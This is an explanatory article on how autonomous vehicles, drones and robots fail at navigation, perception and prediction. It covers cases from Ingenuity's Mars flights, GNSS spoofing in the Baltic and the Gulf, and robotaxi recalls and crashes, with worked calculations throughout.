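### Two flights of the Ingenuity helicopter

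NASA's Ingenuity helicopter flew on Mars from 2021 to 2024 without satellite positioning. Its inertial sensors measured acceleration and rotation, and a downward-facing camera supplied 30 images a second to correct the drift. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly* explains that the software used each image's timestamp to predict where known surface features should appear. It then used the difference between the predicted and actual places to correct its estimate of the helicopter's position, speed and orientation.

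On the sixth flight of the Mars helicopter Ingenuity, on 22 May 2021, one navigation image was lost about 54 seconds after take-off. Losing one image would have done little harm by itself, but every later image then arrived with the wrong timestamp. The software kept correcting its estimates for errors that did not exist, and the helicopter swung back and forth, rolling and pitching by more than 20 degrees.

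By a rough calculation, if the timestamps were off by one frame, features on the ground would appear about 13 cm from their predicted positions to a helicopter flying at 4 m/s. At a height of 10 m, rotating at 20 degrees per second would shift them by another 12 cm, so each tilt the helicopter made to correct a false error could create a new one.

Ingenuity landed within about 5 m of its target. NASA attributes this to the control system's margin for timing errors and to an earlier decision to ignore the camera during the last part of the descent. The engineers had done this to keep the motion estimates smooth near the ground, but on this flight it also removed the source of the error, and the swinging stopped before touchdown.

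Ingenuity's 72nd flight, on 18 January 2024, was a short vertical hop to 12 m. According to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), about 20 seconds after take-off, just after the descent had begun, the navigation system could no longer find enough surface features to track. By 32 seconds the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped communicating. Photographs indicate that it landed at high horizontal speed. It most likely hit the slope of a sand ripple and tipped so abruptly that all four rotor blades snapped.

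Engineers had designed the system for flat, pebbly ground and up to five flights, but by 2024 Ingenuity was flying over steep, nearly featureless sand. Without usable images, small orientation errors quickly become speed errors. In Martian gravity, a one-degree tilt error makes the estimated horizontal speed wrong by about 0.8 m/s after 12 s. JPL is cautious about the cause because several scenarios fit the data and investigators had neither a flight recorder nor witnesses. The evidence for the timestamp fault on flight 6 is stronger because the fault appears in the telemetry.

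### Navigation under water

A submersible also has to navigate without satellites, often for hours. One that inspects a pipeline at 1.5 m/s covers 5.4 km in an hour. In that time, a heading error of one degree puts it 94 m to one side, and an unmeasured current of 0.2 m/s carries it 720 m. Sonar that measures speed over the seabed can remove most of the error from the current, but only while the seabed is within range.

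Planning can make the drift worse. *Underwater Embodied Intelligence for Autonomous Robots* (Xu, Xie et al., 2026) describes a cycle in which poor sensing biases the planner, the resulting manoeuvres use more energy or make the vehicle less stable, and its position estimate gets even worse. The submersible in the example might search for the pipeline in the wrong place and drift farther as it searches.

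The planner can reduce the uncertainty by sending the vehicle past recognisable features or up to the surface for a satellite fix, but either takes time and energy. Rising 1,000 m at 1 m/s takes 17 minutes, during which the same current carries the submersible another 200 m. The fix may then be almost a kilometre from the predicted position. The filter will reject this fix, its first correct position in over an hour, unless its calculated uncertainty has grown enough to allow for the difference.

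### Jamming and spoofing

Vehicles that can receive satellite signals may still lose them to interference. Jamming masks the signals with radio noise so that the receiver cannot calculate a position. Spoofing replaces them with stronger counterfeit signals, which cause the receiver to calculate a false position. A jammed vehicle can detect that it has no fix and fall back on dead reckoning, but a spoofed vehicle may travel in the wrong direction without detecting an error.

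Defense News' *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (2026) reports that several Ukrainian strike drones aimed at targets in Russia ended up in Baltic airspace. On 7 May 2026 one hit an oil depot in Latvia, and on 19 May a Romanian fighter shot down another over Estonia. Lithuania and Ukraine blame Russian spoofing. Russia denies steering the drones and says the incursions are evidence that the Baltic states are helping Ukraine. Researchers from Gdynia Maritime University and the University of Colorado traced interference in the region to two sites in the Russian territory of Kaliningrad. Their finding supports the claim that Russia interferes with satellite signals, but does not show what happened to any particular drone.

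*Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* reports that Lithuania's communications regulator told Reuters Kaliningrad had 36 spoofing antennas, up from three in early 2025, with a range of up to 450 km. The regulator did not explain how the range was measured. It is plausible for an airliner at an altitude of 11 km, but the Earth's curvature would normally put a drone at 500 m below the horizon of a 30 m mast beyond about 115 km. A low-flying drone therefore probably has to pass much closer to a transmitter to be spoofed.

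War has also disrupted navigation in the Gulf. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) cites an estimate by the shipping analysts Windward that interference affected more than 1,100 commercial ships on 28 February 2026, the day the US and Israel began their strikes on Iran. Some ships' systems placed them at airports or a nuclear power plant. By 3 March, Lloyd's List Intelligence had counted 1,735 incidents affecting 655 vessels. Most incidents lasted three to four hours.

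Later counts are harder to interpret. An expert told a UK parliamentary hearing that jamming affected 970 ships a day in the Strait of Hormuz in June, according to The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026). That figure probably includes ships at anchor or elsewhere in the Gulf, because UKMTO, a British office that monitors threats to merchant ships, lists only 1,450 full transits of the strait between 28 February and 6 August in its *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026). The transit count excludes ships that had switched off their position broadcasts. UKMTO also noted in August that reports of interference were below their March peak.

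None of these figures measures accidents. Two specialists whom Hunt interviewed linked interference to the collision of the tankers Adalynn and Front Eagle in June 2025, but the Front Eagle's operator called it a navigational incident. Crewed ships can fall back on a lookout and a paper chart, whereas an unmanned boat depends on its sensors, and interference can affect several of them at once. Ships broadcast their satellite positions to avoid collisions, so a spoofed tanker may appear to other vessels miles from its true position. According to UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference*, GPS also synchronises ships' clocks and radar equipment. Radar may therefore be a less independent backup than it appears.

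A filter can easily reject data that shows a ship suddenly jumping to an airport. A false track that starts at the ship's true position and slowly diverges is harder to detect, and Hunt notes that spoofers can imitate a specific route. Since 2025, Europe's Galileo satellites have let receivers check whether navigation data is authentic. A receiver that detects false data can discard it, but it still needs a true signal or another way to determine its position. Newer Ukrainian drones carry antennas that filter out spoofed signals, as well as cameras and inertial sensors for when satellite positioning fails.

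### Integrity monitoring

*Towards Resilient UAV* (2019) explains that when a position estimate from a drone's satellite and inertial sensors passes the chi-squared test, this means only that there is not enough evidence of an attack. The estimate may still be wrong, so the paper also requires an analysis of how reliable it remains during an attack.

Integrity monitoring, which aviation has long used for satellite positioning, provides a bound on the position error, called the protection level. The true error should exceed this bound only with a very small, stated probability. Engineers also set an alert limit, the largest error the current task can tolerate. The monitor raises an alarm when the protection level exceeds the alert limit, even if the actual error is small.

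For the car in the 3.6 m lane, the alert limit is 0.8 m to either side. If errors are normally distributed and the acceptable risk is one in ten million, the protection level is 5.33 times the standard error. A standard error of 10 cm gives a protection level of 0.53 m, which is within the limit, while 20 cm gives 1.07 m, which exceeds it and triggers the alarm. A satellite fix with a standard error of 4 m gives about 21 m, which may be good enough for choosing between motorways but not for staying in a lane.

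This calculation covers ordinary noise. To allow for a faulty satellite, the monitor can recalculate the position with each satellite left out in turn and widen the bound to cover the differences. Four satellites are enough for a position, a fifth lets the receiver detect one faulty signal, and a sixth lets it identify that signal. Spoofing can defeat this method because an attacker can imitate all the satellites consistently, which keeps the bound small around a false position. The monitor needs an independent source, such as inertial sensors or a lidar map, to detect that the position is false.

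Without position fixes, the protection level has to grow at least as fast as dead reckoning can drift. If the accelerometer bias is at most 0.001 g and there are no other errors, a car that loses every fix can guarantee its place in the lane for about 13 s. A boat in open water with an alert limit of 100 m has more than two minutes. After the alarm, the car still has to slow down or pull over, and its position estimate keeps getting worse as it does.

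## Missed and misread obstacles

A car whose position estimate is accurate to 10 cm can still hit a mattress in its lane if the software fails to detect the mattress or misclassifies it as something harmless.

### From points and pixels to objects

Distant objects return few lidar points. If a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically, about 90 hit an adult pedestrian at 20 m, but only about 10 at 60 m. If the software groups points up to 0.5 m apart into one object, it merges a child standing 0.3 m from a parked van with the van. A shorter grouping distance separates the two, but it may split a lorry into two objects where dark paint returns few points.

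Most systems interpret camera images with a neural network trained on labelled pictures. *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman) distinguishes three tasks. Classification assigns a type to an object, object detection also locates it, and semantic segmentation labels every pixel, for example as road or pedestrian. A detector often proposes several overlapping boxes for one object, each with a score between 0 and 1. Non-maximum suppression then keeps the box with the highest score and deletes others that overlap it heavily. If one pedestrian stands partly behind another, this step may delete the second person's box.

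The free-space map is commonly a grid in which each cell has a probability of being occupied. Suppose a cell starts at 50% and an echo is 2.3 times as likely when the cell is occupied as when it is empty. Three echoes multiply the odds by about 12 and raise the probability to 92%. A cell behind a van gets no readings and stays at 50%, so the planner can tell unknown space from empty space. The grid can also register a solid object that the network was not trained to recognise.

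This calculation treats each echo as independent evidence. Three echoes from one cloud of steam are closer to a single piece of evidence, but the formula still gives 92%.

### Setting the threshold

The software reports an object when its score exceeds a threshold. In principle, the right threshold depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that an obstacle is real, M the cost of failing to brake for a real one and F the cost of braking for nothing. Braking is the better choice when

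p > F/(F + M)

If missing an obstacle is a thousand times as harmful as braking unnecessarily, the car should brake whenever the probability that a detected obstacle is real exceeds about 0.1%. Almost all detections near that threshold would be false.

Braking for an obstacle that does not exist, known as phantom braking, is also dangerous. A car at 29 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s² stops in 70 m. A lorry behind it at the same speed, whose driver reacts after 1.5 s and brakes at 4 m/s², takes 149 m to stop. If the car brakes to a standstill, the lorry will hit it unless the gap between them was at least 79 m when the car began to brake.

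Designers can reduce phantom braking by requiring several detections in a row before the vehicle brakes. At ten frames a second, a detector with one false report in a thousand frames produces one about every 100 seconds. If the errors are independent, three in a row occur about once in three years of continuous driving. A car at 29 m/s travels only 5.8 m while waiting for the second and third frames. But steam over a manhole may trigger the detector in every frame, in which case waiting helps little.

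The car can also respond to weak evidence by slowing gently, which shortens its stopping distance and gives the lorry driver time to adjust.

### Misses that repeat

Missed objects raise the same problem of independence. If a detector misses an object in 10% of frames, and each miss is independent of the last, the probability of missing it in ten straight frames is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. The ten frames take one second, so the detector would almost certainly find the object in time.

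A detector may miss an unfamiliar object in every frame. Suppose a network recognises nine out of ten overturned trailers in every frame and never recognises the tenth. Its average miss rate is 10% per frame, and the probability that it misses a trailer in ten straight frames is also 10%. More frames would not help unless the trailer began to look different as the car approached. A detector whose misses were independent between frames could have the same average but would almost never miss ten in a row, so engineers also need to measure how long misses last and whether they end before the car has to brake.

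Missing rare objects hardly affects the average detection rate. If a test set contains 100,000 objects and ten of them are overturned trailers, missing all ten lowers the overall rate by 0.01 percentage points. Adding 300 frames of one trailer is much closer to adding one test than 300, because the frames all show the same object.

A large fleet often encounters rare objects. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 4,488 driverless cars in November 2026. If each car drove 250 km a day, the fleet would encounter an object that appears once every million kilometres about once a day. If the cars consistently missed 10% of such objects, one would go undetected about every nine days.

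More training images help a network recognise the kinds of objects they show. A free-space map built from lidar gives some protection against other obstacles, because an object such as a trailer blocks the laser whether or not the network recognises it.

### The crane in Tolleson

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. According to NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025), a third-party copy of the NTSB's record, Amazon's ground crews normally scanned the area from rooftops twice a day, in the morning and around midday. They found no obstructions at 06:58. Workers then raised the crane between 07:30 and 08:00, and the first drone hit it at 09:49.

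The FAA describes the MK30's flight path as fixed before take-off, so the planning software would not have routed either drone around the crane. The first drone flew east at about 200 feet, with no recorded turn or descent, until its data stopped about 150 feet short of the crane. At its maximum cruising speed of 73 mph, it would have covered the remaining distance in 1.4 seconds.

The second drone took off more than seven minutes after the first one hit the crane. NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025) places it at about 200 feet, then at only 60 feet four seconds later, when contact with it ended about 160 feet east of the crane. According to FLYING, it was unclear whether this descent came before the impact. Since the drone was flying east and had already passed the crane, it was probably falling after hitting the boom.

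The crane operator estimated that the crane reached 197 feet and that the drones hit it at 150 to 165 feet, well below the altitude in the drones' data. Either estimate could be wrong by a few metres, but a planned clearance of three feet would have been far too small either way.

Six months before the collisions, FLYING reported that Amazon had tested the MK30's obstacle avoidance with construction cranes. Yet Amazon's description of the drone mentions avoiding ground obstacles only during the delivery descent, and mentions evading only other aircraft during the rest of the flight. The cameras may have missed the crane, the software may have detected it too late, or the software may not have been designed to avoid a crane at cruising height. The NTSB's factual reports give no probable cause.

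Niles reports in *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane* that, according to an Amazon spokesperson, the company's review found no issue with the drones or their supporting technology. If so, the system met its specification and still failed to avoid the crane. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, argued that two crashes into one obstacle pointed to a systemic problem. This inference is reasonable because drones with the same software and route may miss the same obstacle.

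Amazon added more visual inspections for cranes. These would shorten the time a new crane goes unnoticed, but the workers in Tolleson put theirs up in only half an hour, so a crane could still go up between inspections.

Wires are harder to detect than cranes. A cable 1 cm thick and 20 m away appears half a pixel wide to a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. At that distance, lidar beams 0.2 degrees apart are 7 cm apart, so the cable may lie between them. Stereo cameras also have trouble with a cable that runs parallel to the line between the two lenses, because the cable looks the same all along its length and the software cannot match a point in one image to the same point in the other.

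In November 2025, an Amazon MK30 delivery drone clipped an internet cable as it climbed from a customer's garden in Waco, Texas. FLYING reports that the drone made what Amazon calls a "safe contingent landing", with some damage to its propellers and no injuries.

### Floodwater, holes and deceptive objects

Software can detect something and still misjudge the danger. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) mentions an earlier Waymo recall over how its cars detected and responded to poles. In another recall, Waymo reported that its cars might fail to recognise a freeway construction zone, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

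On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit in San Antonio, Texas. Waymo told NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be impassable and "proceeded at reduced speed". The water then swept the car into a creek, according to *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters* (Ferrell, 2026).

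The detector had therefore produced a useful warning, but the software handled it wrongly. The filing gives no cause. One plausible difficulty is that a camera or lidar may locate the water's surface without measuring its depth. A car that weighs 2,100 kg and covers 8 m² starts to float when the water rises about 26 cm above its underside, if little gets inside. Water that deep may look much like a puddle from a distance.

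Slowing down is a sensible response to a puddle, and it gives the software more time to reassess the obstacle. A car that has already slowed to 5 m/s can stop in about 7 m on a wet road, assuming a 0.5 s delay and braking at 3 m/s². But the extra time helps only if the software gets better information as the car approaches, or stops the car when the obstacle remains uncertain.

As an interim remedy, Waymo changed the maps and weather controls of all 3,791 affected cars on the day of the incident to keep them away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This reduces encounters with water but does not improve the cars' judgement of it, and it depends on predicting where water will collect. NHTSA noted in a letter dated 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that Waymo still had to supply the final remedy.

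A deep dry hole also looks nearly identical to a shallow dip until it is too late to brake. A sensor 1.5 m above the road can see only the top 4 cm of the far wall of a hole 0.5 m wide and 20 m away. A car at 10 m/s needs about 13 m to stop on a dry road, and at that distance its sensor can still see only the top 6 cm.

Some objects cause detection errors, by accident or by design. A life-size photograph of a cyclist on the back of a van may register as a cyclist. An attacker with a copy of the network could test thousands of printed patterns to find one that reliably lowered the detection score of the object carrying it. The same error would then recur from frame to frame, so more frames would not help. Lidar would still measure the object's true shape, but this would help only if the fusion software did not override the lidar data with the camera's result.

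### Tracking and the Tempe crash

The software detects objects separately in each frame, so it needs tracking to link the detections into a history of each object. It predicts where a known object should appear next and assigns the nearest plausible detection to that object. If two cyclists cross paths, the software may swap their tracks. It also has to determine how many missed frames to allow before deleting a track.

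Estimating an obstacle's speed reliably requires its track history. Suppose each measurement of a pedestrian's position has a standard error of 0.2 m. Two measurements 0.1 s apart give a speed with a standard error of 2.8 m/s, twice a normal walking pace. Taking them 2 s apart reduces the error to 0.14 m/s. Software that discards the history can no longer distinguish a person standing still from one walking into the road.

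An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. Yatbaz and colleagues summarise the crash as a failure to detect and track her correctly. The NTSB found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing her label between vehicle, bicycle and other. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

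The detector therefore reported something in the road, so a person watching only for missed detections might have thought it was working. A tracker can avoid this error by storing an object's motion separately from its label, since changing the label does not alter where the object has been. The NTSB named the human operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

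### Hidden people and a hidden police officer

Tracking can preserve information about an object that goes out of sight, but not about one that was hidden from the start. In January 2026, a child got out of a vehicle in a queue near a school in Santa Monica, California, and crossed the road quickly between two stopped vehicles. According to the NTSB, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. Geo News describes her injuries as minor.

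By a rough calculation, a child running at 3 m/s who comes into view 1.5 m from the car's path reaches it in 0.5 s. At 17 mph, a car that takes 0.5 s to start braking travels 3.8 m in that time and needs 8.6 m in total to stop. At 10 mph, it needs about 4 m. Faster detection would help a little, but the main remedy is for the car to slow down before it reaches gaps between stopped vehicles, on the assumption that a child might be there.

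When a detected pedestrian walks behind a van, the software can keep her track and widen the area where she might be. At 1.5 m/s, she could be anywhere within 3 m of her last position after two seconds. If the software deletes the track too early, it treats her as a new object with no history when she reappears. Keeping the track too long may make the car wait for someone who has gone indoors.

A police officer's order to stop stays in force until someone cancels it, so a vehicle needs to remember the order differently from the officer's position, which becomes less certain with every second out of view. Waymo recall 26E087, filed on 19 November 2026, concerns a car that did not stay stopped. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, states that the car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily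 hid the officer.

The motoring site AutoSpies, citing the filing, reports in *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* that the crash happened on 8 May at a junction where officers were directing traffic by hand. The car stopped when an officer signalled, and then cross traffic blocked its view of the officer. The junction appeared clear, so the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies concludes that the software lost the instruction when it lost sight of the officer, but the software may instead have kept the instruction and treated a clear junction as permission to go.

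Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-14977* (2026), a copy of Waymo's crash report to NHTSA with the day removed, probably describes the same collision. In the report, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped at a junction where police were directing traffic and moved off after the cross traffic had cleared. An officer had directed another car into the junction, and the two cars collided while the Waymo car was slowing to yield. Nobody reported an injury. The report does not mention a signal to the Waymo car or a hidden officer, so anyone relying on it alone could conclude that the car misjudged a gap in traffic.

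Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November. If the rule were only to wait for a new signal from an officer, a car could wait indefinitely after the officers had left. The software also needs evidence that they have stopped directing traffic, or a way to ask a person.

### Monitoring perception

A monitor that estimates when perception is unreliable could slow the car before an error leads to a failure. Yatbaz and colleagues call this kind of monitoring introspection and describe four approaches to it. They distinguish it from ordinary fault detection because a neural network can fail on an unfamiliar scene even when all the hardware works.

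The simplest way to identify possible misreadings is to use the network's own confidence, but the stated value may be unrealistic. Engineers can calibrate it so that, for example, 99% of the detections with a confidence of 99% are correct. This average can hide frequent errors on rare objects. Suppose a network assigns 99% confidence to 10,000 detections and is right about 99% of the 9,990 familiar objects but only half of the 10 unfamiliar ones. Its overall accuracy is 98.95%, so the calibration looks almost perfect. Comparing several networks may reveal more errors, unless they all learned from the same pictures and make the same mistake.

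Another approach trains a second program to estimate when the detector's performance has dropped. This estimate can also be wrong, because the program has no correct answers to check against while the car is driving. A third approach compares the current scene with the system's past experience in similar conditions, but this comparison is of limited use in a new place or on a road that has changed.

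The remaining approach looks for inconsistencies, such as a tracked object that the detector no longer detects. Yatbaz and colleagues point out that this approach needs enough correct results to reveal the wrong ones. It might have worked in Tempe, where the label for one object kept changing. In San Antonio, a perception monitor might have found no error, since the car had detected the water.

False alarms limit all four approaches. Suppose perception is unreliable during one second in 10,000, and a monitor catches 90% of those seconds but also raises an alarm in 1% of the reliable ones. In 10,000 seconds, or a little under three hours, it raises about 100 false alarms and on average 0.9 true ones. To average one false alarm in ten hours of driving, it could raise a false alarm in only one reliable second out of 36,000, and an alarm threshold that strict would probably miss more real errors.

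The monitor may also miss the same objects as the detector. If the detector misses 10% of unfamiliar objects and an independent monitor catches 90% of those, 1% of unfamiliar objects go undetected. If the two were trained on similar data and the monitor catches only half of the detector's misses, 5% go undetected.

The tolerable number of false alarms depends on what the car does after each one. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that an alarm could trigger a minimum-risk manoeuvre in a Level 4 car or a handover to the driver in a Level 3 car. Stopping on a motorway 100 times in three hours would be far more dangerous than having no monitor. If the car only slowed by a few metres per second until the alarm cleared, the same monitor might be useful, though passengers would notice the car slowing every 100 seconds for no visible reason.

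## Wrong predictions about moving traffic

A car can detect a bus, label it correctly and measure its position to within a few centimetres, but still hit it because the software predicted that the bus would keep moving. The planner has to rely on forecasts of where each road user will be over the next few seconds.

### Three ways to forecast

The simplest way to predict traffic is to assume that everything keeps its present speed and direction. A cyclist riding at 5 m/s would then be 10 m farther along the road in two seconds. This constant-velocity forecast needs little data and works well for about a second, but its error can grow with the square of time. If the car ahead starts braking at 3 m/s², the forecast is wrong by 1.5 m after one second and by 13.5 m after three.

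A driver approaching a junction may go straight on or turn, so many systems forecast several paths and give each a probability. The planner has to keep the paths separate, because the average of a left turn and a right turn may lead into a wall. It also has to consider the less likely paths. Suppose an oncoming car has a 10% chance of turning across the vehicle's lane, and carrying on would cause a collision in half of those cases. Carrying on then has a 5% risk of collision (0.1 × 0.5), which is far too high, even though the oncoming car's most likely path is harmless.

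Forecasts of other traffic usually ignore the effect of the vehicle's own movements. On a busy motorway, a gap may open only after a merging car has signalled and moved towards the line. Interactive models therefore forecast how each party will react to the other. Companies disclose little about the models they use on the road, but *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reports that Waymo uses both "fast- and slow-thinking AI" to predict what other road users will do.

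### What an average error leaves out

Engineers commonly score a forecasting model by the average distance between the predicted and actual positions. A model that is wrong by 0.3 m in 999 forecasts and by 15 m in one has an average error of 0.31 m. A model that is wrong by 0.5 m every time scores worse but may never cause a collision.

The average also ignores the direction of an error. Predicting a pedestrian's position 1 m too far along the pavement rarely matters, but predicting it 1 m back from the kerb when she is stepping off may be fatal. Because most road users in a typical recording are parked or moving steadily, a constant-velocity model can also score well without predicting any turns.

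Some tests let a model predict six paths and score only the one closest to the true path. A model that gives the true path a probability of 1% can score as well as one that gives it 90%, although a planner would act very differently on the two forecasts. A more useful test would run the planner on each forecast and check whether the resulting motion leads to a collision.

### The freezing robot

Forecasts that account for uncertainty can cause the opposite problem. For example, a delivery robot 0.6 m wide might face three pedestrians walking towards it side by side, with gaps of 1.5 m between them. If each pedestrian might drift up to 0.3 m to either side per second, the part of each gap that is certain to stay clear shrinks by 0.6 m per second. After 1.5 s, it is no wider than the robot. If the pedestrians are more than 1.5 s away, the planner finds no safe path between them, so the robot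 stops.

Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the freezing-robot problem in their 2010 paper *Unfreezing the Robot*. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls the growth of these danger zones an "uncertainty explosion". Better forecasts of each individual's movement would shrink the zones, but Trautman and Krause argued that even perfect ones would not solve the problem. A dense crowd may have no wide enough gap until people make one, so a robot that assumes they will walk as if it were not there may never find a way through.

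Their remedy was joint prediction, which forecasts the robot's path and everyone else's together. The software considers combinations of possible paths and reduces the probability of those in which the robot and a person come too close. *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017) gives a version of the interaction term. At each moment, it multiplies the probability of a combination by

ψ = 1 − exp(−d²/2γ)

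where d is the distance between the robot and the person, and γ sets how much room they keep. With γ at 0.25 m², the factor is 0.39 at a distance of 0.5 m and almost exactly 1 at 2 m. The most probable combination may have the robot moving slightly left while the pedestrian moves slightly right. The robot takes the first step of its part, observes what the pedestrian does, and calculates again.

There is good evidence that modeling cooperation helps. In 2013, Trautman, Krause and two colleagues published the results of 488 robot runs through a university cafeteria. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best planner that did.

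The same formula has a weakness, because it makes collisions improbable in the forecast whether or not the pedestrian has noticed the robot. *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* acknowledges that the interaction term treats everyone as equally flexible, which makes a person reading a phone as likely to step aside in the forecast as someone watching the robot. *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2017) describes the original term as hand-crafted and instead learns from data how people adjust to one another. A learned model can still be wrong about a particular person. People standing still are another difficulty. *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020) expects the cooperative method to work for people in motion, but a robot may have to ask a standing group to move, and the paper describes an earlier system that did so with speech and touch.

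If 95% of pedestrians step aside, a robot that meets 1,000 people a day will meet 50 who don't. It can still use joint prediction safely if it keeps the option of stopping. At 1.5 m/s, with a 0.5 s delay and braking at 2 m/s², it stops in 1.3 m. A pedestrian walking towards it at 1.4 m/s covers about 1.8 m while it stops. The robot can therefore head for a narrow gap until the pedestrian is a little over 3 m away, and stop if she has not begun to move aside. A car merging at motorway speed has to commit much earlier.

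### A bus that bent and a pickup that did not follow

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors company, ran into the back of a city bus in San Francisco. The bus had a front and a rear section joined by a flexible coupling. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) explains that the car detected both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop. The rear section then hid the front one, and the bus began to slow. The software calculated that the hidden front was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late.

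The software wrongly predicted that the hidden front section would keep moving and pull the visible rear section along. Tracking hidden objects is often sensible, but here the software gave more weight to its forecast for the front section than to direct measurements of the rear section slowing down. The car was travelling at about 10 mph, according to Government Technology, slow enough to stop within a few metres. Cruise traced the fault to a software release from January 2023 and updated all 300 affected systems within two days of the crash.

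Waymo's cars made a different mistake about two connected vehicles in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. One car hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards. Silicon Republic's *Waymo issues software recall after two cars hit the same truck* describes the pickup as angled across a centre turn lane and a traffic lane. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had passengers, and Waymo (2024) reported no injuries and minor damage.

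Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* states that the wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle were turned, which kept the pickup at an angle to the tow truck and prevented it from tracking behind. Waymo states that its software predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly because of this "persistent orientation mismatch", but does not give the predicted path. The software probably assumed either that a vehicle travels in the direction it points or that a towed vehicle follows the one in front. The first assumption alone could cause a large error. If a vehicle moving at 10 m/s points 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, a forecast based on its orientation is wrong by 3.4 m after one second, almost the width of a lane.

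Waymo began updating its cars on 20 December 2023 and filed the recall in February 2024. The scenario was unusual, as the company said, but two cars with the same software mishandled it.

In both cases, the car had measurements that could have revealed the error before the impact. A vehicle can store its forecast and compare it with the measured position half a second later, much as a Kalman filter compares a prediction with a measurement. If the pickup is repeatedly a metre or more from its predicted position, the planner can discard the model and extrapolate from the pickup's measured motion. That forecast would be crude, but it would not depend on knowing how tow trucks or articulated buses work.

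### The child in Santa Monica

Software can also fail to predict the movements of someone it has not yet detected. On 23 January 2026, for example, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a nine-year-old girl who ran out between stopped vehicles. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), released on 3 March, places the crash in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 m) past the end of a 15 mph school zone. The road was dry and the weather clear.

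Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind a tall SUV, and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. The NTSB gives no impact speed. A car travelling at 17 mph that brakes firmly after a 0.5 s delay is still moving at 6 mph after 8.0 m, and needs about another 0.6 m to stop.

At 15 mph, the limit that had applied 12 m earlier, the car would have stopped before reaching the girl if she had come into view at the same distance and the car had reacted as quickly. Under constant braking, slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes the same distance as stopping from √(17² − 6²), or 15.9 mph, however strong the brakes are.

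Waymo's defence compares the car with a human driver. Its model predicts that a fully attentive person in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph, with more than five times the energy of an impact at 6 mph. If that person braked as hard as the car in the calculation above, they must have started braking about 0.35 s later. But a person who reacted that late would still have stopped in time if they had been driving at 13 mph.

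Critics of the comparison focus on the car's approach speed. Koopman objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that Waymo's model measures the response to a visible child and leaves out whether the car should have been more cautious beforehand. He argues that a child appearing between vehicles during school drop-off is an ordinary event. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) quotes him as saying that young drivers have quicker reflexes but old drivers have much better safety records. Koopman also suggests that a careful driver might have chosen a different route.

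There was plenty of evidence that children might be nearby. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. It describes the SUV as double-parked, whereas the NTSB, which reviewed video, places it in a queue at a stop sign. According to police cited in the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*, the girl had crossed away from the crosswalk and the guard. That may affect who was at fault, but children often cross in the wrong place, and a planner has to allow for it.

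Koopman's description of a robot that drives at the posted limit until it detects a conflict does not quite fit, because the car was travelling 8 mph below the limit. It may have slowed for the queue, or it may have been accelerating after turning out of the street by the school. The car's planned speed and its forecasts for the seconds before the girl appeared would help show which. NHTSA asked Waymo for video combined with the car's planned paths and the predicted trajectories of other road users, but the public copy of Waymo's reply contains only the questions. As of 7 September 2026, the NTSB had not published a probable cause.

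No rule can remove the risk completely, since a child who runs out close to the car can reach its path before the brakes act. A planner that had to rule out every hidden child would never drive past a parked van, which is the freezing-robot problem again. It has to choose a speed based on how likely a hidden child is. Near a school at 8.30 a.m., that estimate should be high, and slowing from 17 mph to 10 mph adds only about nine seconds when passing 100 m of stopped cars. Moving away from the stopped cars also helps, since each extra metre gives the car another third of a second to brake if the child runs at 3 m/s.

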